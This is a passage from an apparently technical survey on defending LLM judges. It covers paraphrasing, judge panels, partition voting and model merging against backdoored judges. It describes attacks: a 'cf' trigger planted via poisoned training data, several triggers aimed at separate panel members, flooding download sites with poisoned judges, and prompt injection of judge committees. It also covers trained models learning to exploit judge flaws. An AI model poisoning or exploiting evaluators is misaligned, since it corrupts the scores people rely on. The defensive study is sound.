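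Paraphrasing can make a good answer worse, for example by dropping a condition or making a cautious statement sound definite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies such changes in certainty in rewritten radiology findings and science news. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally accepted synonyms and changes in word order, but strongly penalized small shifts in fact or intent and inferences the original did not support. A judge scoring for accuracy should penalize these errors too, so an honest candidate would lose points for the paraphraser's mistakes.

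Rewritten code is easier to check than rewritten prose. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked a large coding model to restyle short Python programs without changing what they do. They discarded the 2% of rewrites that produced different output on the test cases. A defender could run the same check and use the original program when the rewrite fails, but this would also bring back any trigger in it. Paraphrasing can also break a required format, such as valid JSON or a length of exactly 100 words, so a script should check the format on the original answer.

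*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. The passages had been rewritten with different lengths and sentence structures, and a second model had checked that each kept its meaning. The judges still tended to rate short passages lower, so a paraphraser that condenses an answer may lower its score without removing any content.

### A wrong but fluent answer against a right but clumsy one

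Suppose two candidates are asked how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. One writes, "its 2h25 becuse 2 hours til 16:40 then 25 min," which is clumsy but correct. The other answers more fluently but overstates the time by ten minutes: "Subtracting the departure time from the arrival time shows that the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes."

The rubric gives 6 points for the correct result and up to 4 for clear writing. An accurate judge gives the correct but clumsy answer 6 + 1 = 7 points and the wrong but fluent answer 0 + 4 = 4. A judge biased toward fluent text gives the wrong answer 4 of the 6 points for the result. The table shows how each judge would score different paraphrases.

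| Text that the judge scores | Accurate judge, clumsy answer | Accurate judge, fluent answer | Biased judge, clumsy answer | Biased judge, fluent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Faithful paraphrases | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Paraphrases that also correct the wrong result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrases that miscopy "25 min" as 35 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A faithful paraphrase corrects the biased judge's verdict, because the wrong answer no longer has an advantage in style. The accurate judge's verdict was already right, but the paraphrase raises the clumsy answer's score from 7 to 10. This does no harm when comparing these two answers, but on a leaderboard of pointwise scores it is unfair to a third candidate that wrote a clear and correct answer without help and also gets 10. An unfaithful paraphrase makes the two answers equal whichever judge scores them.

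### How much of the preference for style is bias

Real judges can be about as biased as the one in the example. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie, which would have been the right verdict. The style bias is

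b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers prose),

so it is 0 for a fair judge and 1 for a judge that always picks markdown. Soumik measured length bias in the same way with another 50 pairs. These consisted of a short answer, on average 64 words long, and an expanded version of about 178 words that added no new facts. A positive value means that the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias |
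|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A judge that never calls a tie and has a style bias of +0.76 picks markdown 88% of the time. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A preference for markdown may be reasonable rather than a bias, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human figure is rough, because the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. The preference also varies by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every comparison of mathematical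 answers, but Claude had no preference in creative writing. Some of the preference in technical subjects may be justified.

Soumik recommends normalizing the formatting before comparing models but did not test this. It should remove the bias toward markdown, because both answers would then have the same formatting, but it would not necessarily make the verdicts agree better with human ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the style bias without any change to the text, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

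Format can also mislead reward models, which are judges trained to output a number. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in a widely used set of mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A rewriter that puts every result in the same format would remove this false clue. The model's accuracy would probably fall, but the lower figure would be a better measure of how well it judges mathematics.

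Rewriting does little for a judge whose errors have other causes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 and graded only two correctly. Some of this small improvement may be chance, because solutions selected for large grading errors tend to be graded a little more accurately the second time.

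### Judges that prefer their own wording

Rewriting might also reduce a judge's preference for answers it wrote itself. Mahbub and Feng studied this with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The judge compared two answers with explanations, one right and one wrong. In some cases, the wrong answer was the judge's own and the right one was a competitor's. When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the share of these cases in which the judge chose the right answer rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi-K2.

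The synonyms did little harm to accuracy elsewhere. When the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right are included, accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +5.4 points and rose for six of nine judges. Thirty human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. These results are encouraging for mild rewriting, but a defense that changes two words will leave most triggers in place.

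A full paraphrase had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it preferred its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that the judge, unable to distinguish the answers by style, chose the one it agreed with. If this is right, making all answers sound alike gives more weight to the judge's false beliefs.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that restyling reduced its measure of self-preference, from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B after a rewrite in an "attractive" style, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after a humorous one. This result may differ from Mahbub and Feng's because these rewrites moved the judge's answers away from its usual style, while theirs moved the competitor's answers toward it. A defender should therefore choose a paraphraser from a different model family than the judge.

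### What a full paraphrase costs

Wu and colleagues made the measurement closest to a paraphrasing defense, using reward models without a backdoor. They told Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each question and both answers while keeping the style and exact meaning, then counted how often a reward model still preferred the answer labeled as better.

They trained the reward model in three ways. The first was standard training on scored answers, and the second added paraphrases of these answers to the training data. The third also penalized the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, by minimizing

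(RM(x, y) − s)² + α · (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

where x is the question, y the answer, ỹ its paraphrase, s the correct score and α the weight of the penalty, which they set to 10. The table gives the accuracy on the original texts and, after the comma, the change in percentage points on paraphrased ones.

| Test set | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
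| Chat | 93.6%, −5.0 | 93.0%, −3.1 | 90.5%, −1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, −6.6 | 67.5%, −6.8 | 66.4%, −6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6%, −11.8 | 79.8%, −2.4 | 78.9%, −3.9 |

All three models scored the same paraphrases, so comparing their losses helps to explain them. On the safety questions, the standard model lost 11.8 points but the second model lost only 2.4. The paraphrases must therefore have preserved most of the difference between good and bad answers, and the standard model was probably relying on particular wording. On difficult chat questions, where the difference between answers is subtle, all three models lost between 6 and 7 points. The paraphraser may have erased that difference, which no training of the judge can restore.

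Special training also lowers accuracy on the original texts, so it isn't always worth it. On paraphrased safety answers, the second model is about 77% accurate and the standard model 73%. On paraphrased difficult chat, the standard model is more accurate, at 64% against 61%.

These losses may differ for a defender, who has no reason to paraphrase the question. The labels also refer to the original answers, and nobody asked people whether the better answer was still better after paraphrasing. A verdict counted as an error could therefore be correct for the paraphrased answers, if paraphrasing made the better one worse.

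### Why results from classification do not carry over

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the text classifiers in *Merge Hijacking* by less than two points, but it may affect a judge's scores more. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning of a film review will nearly always keep it positive or negative, and a news story about football remains a sports story in any wording. The quality of an answer depends on details that a paraphrase can easily change, such as a single digit that makes a solution wrong.

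Judges also have to make finer distinctions than classifiers do. Suppose one answer deserves a point more than another, and the judge's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The judge then ranks the two correctly with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a paraphraser improves the weaker answer by half a point, that probability falls to about 64%. The same edit would rarely change a classifier's output, because most of its inputs are far from the boundary between two classes.

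The errors may also favor particular candidates. A paraphraser that improves clumsy writing helps the same weak model on every question, so testing on more questions will not average the error out. Random errors, such as a classifier mislabeling an extra 2% of reviews, largely cancel out in the totals.

### Limiting the damage

In a pairwise comparison, the defender should rewrite both answers with the same model and the same prompt. If the defender rewrites only one, the judge may compare the answers' writing styles instead of their content. Every candidate's answers on a leaderboard need the same treatment, and the reference answer that some judges receive may need it too. Even with equal treatment, clumsy answers will gain more from rewriting than well-written ones.

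Rewriting is easiest to justify when the rubric covers only content, such as factual accuracy or completeness. If style matters too, the defender can score content on the rewritten text and style on the original, so that a trigger can affect only the style score. If style makes up 20% of a total on a scale from 1 to 5, the attacker can gain at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. This is far less than the 3.4 points that the trigger "cf" added with poisoned weights, but it could still decide a close contest.

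Comparing the scores of both versions, as with back-translation, works for any kind of rewrite. If J is the judge, x the original and R(x) the rewrite, the gap is

D = J(x) − J(R(x)).

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether a judge gives the same score to an answer and to versions that have been paraphrased, reformatted, expanded or shortened. Running this test on honest answers would give the defender the normal gap between original and rewritten scores.

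Some of the gap may reflect a real change in quality. In the RobustJudge experiments, Li and colleagues account for such changes by estimating the quality of translations and summaries with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference. BLEURT scores correlated at 0.87 with human ratings of correctness on a sample of 200 outputs. A defender with reference answers could use BLEURT to subtract the change in quality from the gap.

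The gap between an answer's scores before and after paraphrasing reveals a trigger best when the answer is poor. If "cf" raises an answer's score from 1 to 5 and the paraphrase removes "cf", the four-point gap is easy to notice. An answer that deserves a 4 can gain only one point, which may be within the normal range. Averaging the gaps over many answers helps, because the attacker's model includes the trigger in all of them. If gaps vary with a standard deviation of one point, the average over 80 answers has a standard error of only 0.11, so a consistent one-point advantage would stand out.

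An honest model that uses a lot of markdown could show a consistent gap as well, simply because the judge likes markdown. The defender can test for this by giving a sample of the same originals and rewrites to a second judge, C, that is unlikely to have the same backdoor, and calculating

[J(x) − J(R(x))] − [C(x) − C(R(x))].

If markdown raises both judges' scores equally, this difference is close to zero. A trigger that raises only J's score makes it large. If the paraphrase keeps the trigger, J gives both versions a 5 and the first bracket is zero, so the defender should also look for answers that J scores much higher than C in both versions.

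## Scoring with several judges or several prompts

A second judge without the same backdoor can help to interpret a gap between scores, and in a panel its score also counts toward the verdict. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the judges respond to the trigger, and therefore on where the judges come from.

### Where the members of a panel come from

The easiest way to get several verdicts is to give one judge several prompts. This does little against a backdoor, because every prompt runs through the same poisoned weights with the trigger still in the candidate text. If "cf" gets a 5 under one prompt, it will probably get a 5 under the next. The training in *BadJudge* makes this even more likely, because it paired "cf" with full marks under thousands of different instructions and rubrics.

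A new prompt helps only if it changes something the trigger depends on. For example, a new rubric removes a trigger hidden in the old one, where Tong and colleagues also placed triggers successfully. Reversing the scale so that 1 is the best score may also help. A judge that has learned to write the digit 5 whenever it reads "cf" would then mark the attacker down, but reversal wouldn't stop a judge that has learned to give the best grade, whatever its number. Comparing the two scales would take only a few calls, but a judge fine-tuned on a single scale may also misjudge honest answers when the scale is reversed.

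Judges with different weights can still share a backdoor if they come from the same base model or learned from the same dataset. Five open judges from a download site, for example, may all derive from one base model. Judges from different developers who used different data are the least likely to share a backdoor. But the defender can seldom confirm that judges have separate origins, because commercial developers rarely publish their training data and most of them crawl the same web.

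### Four ways to combine five scores

Suppose a clean judge scores an answer 1.5 and a poisoned judge scores it 4.9. These are the average scores Tong and colleagues measured for "cf" with poisoned weights. The table shows the result for a panel of five judges. In the majority vote, a judge passes the answer if it gives it at least 3.

| Poisoned judges | Mean | Median | Majority | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
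| 0 | 1.50 | 1.5 | fail | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.5 | fail | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 1.5 | fail | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 4.9 | pass | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.22 | 4.9 | pass | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.9 | pass | 4.9 |

Each poisoned judge adds 0.68 points to the mean, enough to decide many leaderboard contests. The median and the majority vote withstand up to two poisoned judges but fail completely with three.

The median looks perfect here only because the honest judges all agree. If five clean judges give an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the median is 3 and the mean 3.2. If the judge that gave the 2 is poisoned and gives a 5 instead, the median rises to 4 and the mean only to 3.8. Suppose instead that honest scores are independent and normally distributed around the same value, with a standard deviation of one point. One judge that always gives top marks then raises the median of five by about 0.3 points on average,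 and two raise it by about 0.85. For an answer that deserves 3.5, one such judge also raises the mean by 0.3. It raises the mean more when the answer is worse, so the median helps most with poor answers, where the attacker has most to gain.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, compared the mean and the median mathematically. They assumed that some share of the judges' scores comes from an arbitrary source instead of honest judgment, and proved that the error of the mean then has no upper limit, however large the panel. This result requires scores that can lie far outside the scale. If a script rejects scores outside a scale from 1 to 5, one judge in five can move the mean by at most 0.8 points. The median has a breakdown point of one half, meaning that an attacker has to control half of the scores to make the result arbitrarily wrong.

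Many judges score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity. For these, Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point z that minimizes the total distance to the judges' score vectors yᵢ:

Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

With a single quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Taking a separate median for each quality can miss a judge whose scores are plausible one by one but odd in combination. Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median with 13 open models as judges, replacing up to half of the scores with simulated errors. It did about 19% better than the mean when the errors affected several qualities together, but the mean did better when the errors were ordinary random noise. None of the judges had a backdoor. Unlike these random errors, a backdoor makes the same judge fail on every one of the attacker's texts.

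Taking the minimum protects against inflated scores unless every judge is poisoned, but it lets a single judge with a backdoor lower a competitor's score by giving the competitor's answers a 1. Accidental failures also lower the score. In the data of Acharya and colleagues, a script counted unreadable judge output as zero, which happened in 3.4% of cases on one benchmark and in 33% for the smallest judge on that benchmark's multilingual prompts. If five judges each fail 3.4% of the time independently, about 16% of answers get at least one zero. Even without such failures, the minimum of five honest scores with independent errors of one point is about 1.2 points below the true value on average. The minimum therefore suits a content filter, where wrongly blocking a text does little harm, better than a leaderboard.

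### Training the judges on separate parts of the data

A defender who trains the judges can limit how many of them a poisoned example reaches. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into k non-overlapping parts, trained one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. They assigned each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from that example alone, so an attacker who inserts one example can't move the others to different parts.

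A guarantee follows from the vote margin. Suppose the winning verdict has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. An inserted example lands in one part and can change at most one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. After r insertions the margin is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2r, so the verdict cannot change as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1.

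Inserting or removing an example counts as one change. Editing an example counts as two, because the edited version may end up in a different part. The guarantee holds for any trigger, including a style or a topic, and the defender doesn't have to find the poisoned examples.

Twenty judges might score an answer as follows: eleven give it a 1, eight give it a 2 and one gives it a 5. The margin is three votes, so one inserted example can't change the verdict, but two could make 2 win by ten votes to nine. An attacker who wants 5 to win has to change at least seven judges, five that gave a 1 and two that gave a 2, which leaves six votes for each of those scores and eight for 5. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, developed an algorithm that calculates this larger, targeted guarantee. If the defender takes the median score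 instead of the most common one, the attacker has to change ten judges to bring it to 5.

Ghitu and Wicker designed their method for models that write whole texts, where the vote on each word influences all the words after it. A panel of judges avoids this difficulty because each judge can write its own feedback and the panel votes only on the final score. The simpler guarantee for classifiers therefore applies.

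The guarantee is small compared with realistic attacks. With k parts, it covers at most k/2 poisoned examples, while the weakest successful attack described for *BadJudge* used about 1,000 out of 100,000. To guarantee protection against 1,000 poisoned examples, a defender would need at least 2,000 judges, each trained on at most 50 examples.

Voting can help beyond what the guarantee covers, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to plant a backdoor. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. The trigger was a black square, and they inserted the poisoned images at random, so the poison reached every part of the training data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for one image classifier trained on all the data and for a vote among 16 classifiers.

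| Poisoned images | Large square, one classifier | Large square, 16 classifiers | Single pixel, one classifier | Single pixel, 16 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 85.2 | 56.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 95.0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 384 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,281 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| 3,843 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 80.9 | 2.1 |

With 128 poisoned images in total, each of the 16 classifiers was trained on 80,000 images, only about eight of them poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time. The vote stopped nearly every attack that used the single-pixel trigger, which is harder to learn. Wang and Feizi attribute this to the absolute number of poisoned examples. A classifier trained on a small part of the data gets too few of them to learn a subtle trigger, even though their share is unchanged.

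The trigger word "cf" is probably like the large square, because it is conspicuous and always the same. If a defender split the *BadJudge* data into 20 parts, an attack with 1,000 poisoned examples would put about 50 in each, and a judge may well learn "cf" from 50. A style or syntax trigger might need more. Results from language models are more encouraging than those from images. Ghitu and Wicker cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks on text generators from 40–48% to below 6%. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a judge.

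Training on less data makes each judge less accurate, and voting recovers only part of the loss. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, into 50 parts and trained a classifier on each. The individual classifiers were right 56.4% of the time, and their vote was right 70.2% of the time. With 250 parts, the classifiers were right 35.2% of the time and their vote 55.7%. Using more parts also weakened the protection, because poor classifiers disagree and the margins shrink. For the typical test image, the vote withstood five poisoned images instead of nine. In Wang and Feizi's experiments on the photographs with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single classifier to 35.9% with a vote among three and 18.3% with a vote among sixteen.

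A judge should lose less accuracy, since its base model can already process text and fine-tuning only teaches it to grade. Levine and Feizi tested something closer to this in another experiment, where every classifier learned general features from all the images without labels, and only the labels were split into 50 parts. Individual accuracy was 89.1%, and the vote reached 90.9%. This version protects only against false labels, because the images themselves must be trustworthy. Splitting a judge's fine-tuning data has the same weakness, because all twenty judges inherit any backdoor already in the base model, which makes the vote margin meaningless.

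Later work has improved the method only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers in a planned way and obtains somewhat larger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible, no defense can beat partition voting by more than a constant factor. Voting with twenty judges also takes twenty calls per verdict. Averaging the judges' weights would take only one call but would give up the guarantee.

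### How many independent votes a panel has

The usual argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one judge, and the advantage grows with the size of the panel. The argument is weaker when the judges tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured by how much. Nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and 100 people had labeled each of them. A judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority of these people. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. If φ is the average of these correlations and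 k the number of judges, the effective number of votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of k equally correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, where σ² is the variance of a single error. n is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so nine judges are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here and between 2.3 and 3.1 across the datasets. With five judges, n is 90% of its value with nine.

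Kohli repeated the measurement on two more sets of language puzzles and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's and with the accuracy a simulation predicts for nine independent judges of the same quality.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
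| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of the four datasets. Panels can still be useful, because a defender without labeled data can't tell which judge is best, and a panel usually beats its average member. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly improved the result, even when the weighting used the correct answers.

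Some of the correlation probably comes from the data. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, where nine sensible judges can easily side with the same minority. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and the answers in RewardBench have definite labels. Mixing developers did not help much. Error correlations were about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

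A larger panel has the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of language puzzle and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's formula. They also measured how well the judges' votes reproduce the spread of human opinion, for example 60% for one label and 40% for another. By this measure the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than 4 people. When the judges classified online comments as toxic or not, a task closer to content filtering, all 32 were worth only 1.7 votes.

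These models span several generations, and newer ones do not seem to err more independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Although Jev works differently, the LLM judges repeated 96% of its most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. When Jev passed uncertain cases to an LLM judge, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the thresholds for passing cases set in hindsight.

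New prompts add even less independence than new judges. When Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, the panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Li and colleagues replaced each judge's answers in turn with those it gave when the options were reordered. Some labels changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new answers were still more closely tied to the rest of the panel than they would have been after random changes of the same size.

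Choosing the judges carefully does help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with weaker judges that made different errors. Diversity, measured as an equivalent number of people, rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They selected and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) applies the idea by adding a judge only if it improves the existing panel's predictions on validation data. A second prompt to the same model can fail to improve them at all.

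### Shared errors and shared backdoors

The effective number of votes measures how correlated the judges' honest errors are, not whether they share a backdoor, so a value near two doesn't mean that a panel of nine can barely withstand one poisoned judge. Five clean judges that always make the same errors are worth a single vote, but if one of them acquires a backdoor, the other four still outvote it. Conversely, five judges with independent honest errors are worth five votes on ordinary text, but if they all learned the trigger "cf" from the same dataset, text containing it compromises all five.

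A single poisoned judge has less influence when the other judges' votes are correlated. Suppose each of five clean judges prefers the attacker's answer in a quarter of pairwise comparisons. If their votes are independent, the attacker wins a majority about 10% of the time. Replacing one with a poisoned judge that always votes for the attacker raises this to 26%, because the attacker then needs only two of the other four votes. If the clean judges always vote alike, the attacker wins 25% of the time with or without the poisoned judge.

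The effective number of votes also can't reveal a backdoor, because researchers calculate it on text without the trigger, where a poisoned judge behaves like any other. For the same reason, selecting judges that make different errors may weaken the defense. It will drop a clean judge that duplicates another, even though that judge's vote would have counted against a backdoor, and it may keep a poisoned judge that makes unusual errors on text without the trigger.

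Agreement within a panel is therefore only limited evidence that a verdict is right. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. An operator who acted only on unanimous verdicts would gain a lot of precision but would have to settle about two thirds of the cases another way. The benchmark items were chosen partly for their difficulty, so the figures would differ in ordinary use. Still, the 9% error rate on unanimous verdicts is far higher than the 0.02% that nine independent judges would produce. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when several judges are likely to overlook the same false statement and checks the panel's acceptances in those cases against sources.

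Requiring all judges to agree before accepting a text is a good defense if only some of them have the backdoor, since one clean judge can block the attacker. If all of them have it, the trigger produces a unanimous verdict, which is the kind the operator trusts most. Checking against sources would catch a text with the trigger if it contains false statements, but not if it is merely poor.

### Committees under prompt injection

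The experiments that come closest to testing panels under attack used prompt injection. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, wrote candidate texts designed to change a judge's verdict and tested them on five judges: two Gemma models, a Llama model, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus. They also tested committees that took the majority verdict or the median score. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The table gives the success rates in percent.

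| Attack | Single judges | Five mixed models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command to give a high score | 29.8–66.7 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| A string of rare words, then a command | 25.3–55.5 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| A command embedded in relevant text | 38.5–67.7 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Text improved by automatic search | 42.9–73.8 | 26.8 | 19.3 |

Committees of seven models with different architectures reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%, and did better than committees of models with the same architecture. In a later thesis, Maloyan reports a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points, but that compares the committees with the weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B. The strongest attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against the most resistant judge, Claude-3-Opus, and 19.3% of the time against the committee of seven, which is still a large reduction but about half the size of the one Maloyan reports.

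Independent voting among the tested judges does not explain these results. The strongest attack succeeded against the five judges 59% of the time on average. If it succeeded against each of seven judges independently at that rate, it would win a majority 68% of the time, because majority voting raises a success rate that is already above 50%. Maloyan acknowledges that Gemma-3-4B does not meet the condition of the jury theorem and attributes the gain to the variety of the models. One plausible explanation is that text optimized for one judge works less well on others. Attacks developed on open models succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 35% of the time. At that rate, an attack would win a majority of seven independent judges 20% of the time, close to the observed 19.3%. However, the description of the experiment lists only five judge models, so it is unclear which seven were on the largest committee.

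These percentages should not be applied to backdoors. An injected command can affect any model that reads it, so every member of the committee is somewhat vulnerable, whereas the trigger word "cf" affects only judges that have the backdoor. If one member of seven has it, a median should resist "cf" better than the committees resisted injected commands. If four members share it, the committee should do much worse, and the variety of architectures that protected it from prompt injection may not help at all.

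### Poison that reaches most of the panel

The easiest way for an attacker to control a majority of the judges is through something they share. The "cf" attack in *BadJudge* worked on judges built on Mistral, Qwen and Llama, with success rates of 93.8%, 90.0% and 78.8%. If these three formed a panel and failed independently, at least two would give a 5, and so would the median, for about 96% of the answers. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 90%. The panel would therefore be no safer than its typical member and perhaps less safe than any of them, even though it combines models from three developers. An attacker can cause this by publishing a poisoned dataset for training judges, without access to anyone's weights.

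A poisoned base model would have a similar effect on all the judges built from it. In the experiment with command-line agents described earlier, a backdoor from the pretraining data survived later clean training, so a defender cannot count on separate fine-tuning to remove it. The published panel experiments do not include this case, so it is unknown how many judges built from one poisoned base would keep a usable backdoor.

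If the panel's judges have separate origins, the attacker can plant a different backdoor in each and put several triggers into one text. Three odd words in a 200-word answer are hardly more conspicuous than one, and ordinary words that a candidate model fits into its sentences would be harder to notice. Each judge should respond only to its own trigger, though nobody appears to have checked whether the triggers interfere with each other. If three of five judges are poisoned, all three backdoors have to work at once for the attacker to control the median score. With the three success rates above, that would happen for about 67% of the answers.

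The harder part for the attacker is getting three poisoned judges onto the panel. If one in ten available judges is poisoned and the defender picks five at random, the chance of picking at least three poisoned ones is just under 1%, compared with 10% for a defender who picks a single judge. The chance that at least one of the five is poisoned is 41%. A panel that uses the median is therefore much safer than a single judge, while one that uses the mean is more likely to be affected, though less severely. These figures assume that each pick has an independent one-in-ten chance of being poisoned. An attacker who uploads many poisoned judges under different names, or gets them to the top of the download rankings, raises these chances considerably.

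### Training a model against the panel

When the panel's score serves as a reward, training favors whatever raises it, with or without an attacker. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this with single judges. The researchers trained models for 300 steps with one judge as the only reward and tracked how often an answer used a known type of loophole, was wrong and still passed. They subtracted the rate at the start of training so that a judge's initial errors did not count as learned exploitation. One model started without any seeded loopholes and trained against a judge that was meant to be exploitable. It produced only 5 loophole answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

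A model can't learn to use a trigger from the judge's rewards unless it writes the trigger during training, which offers some protection against rare triggers. Few models will write "cf" by chance in the middle of an answer. A model is more likely to write in a trigger style by chance, and an attacker can make this more likely by adding some triggered texts to the model's earlier training data.

Once the trigger appears, the way the panel combines its scores matters more than it does on a leaderboard. The study trained its models with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and rewards each in proportion to how far it stands out from the group. In the usual version, an answer's advantage is

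A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven answers get 1.5 from a panel with one poisoned judge in five, and the eighth, which contains the trigger, gets a mean score of 2.18. Its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. With the poisoned judge alone, the eighth answer would get 4.9, and its advantage would again be √7, because the division by s cancels the size of the gap. Averaging in four honest judges therefore does not weaken the lesson at all in this example. In practice, honest scores vary between answers and would partly hide a gap of 0.68. With the median, all eight answers get 1.5 and the model learns nothing about the trigger.

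The median does not stop a model from learning to exploit weaknesses that most of the judges share, so correlated errors are a security problem even when nobody planted them. A model trained against five judges with independent flaws has to find a text that exploits three of them at once, but if three judges share a flaw, it only has to find that one. Most of the judges in Soumik's experiment strongly preferred markdown, so a model rewarded by their median score would soon fill its answers with headings and bullet points.

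## Merging the judge's weights with other models

Model merging combines several judges into one beforehand by averaging their weights. A panel, by contrast, runs every judge for each verdict. After merging, a poisoned judge no longer votes separately, but its backdoor is still part of the average. The defense works only if averaging leaves the backdoor too weak to change the score.

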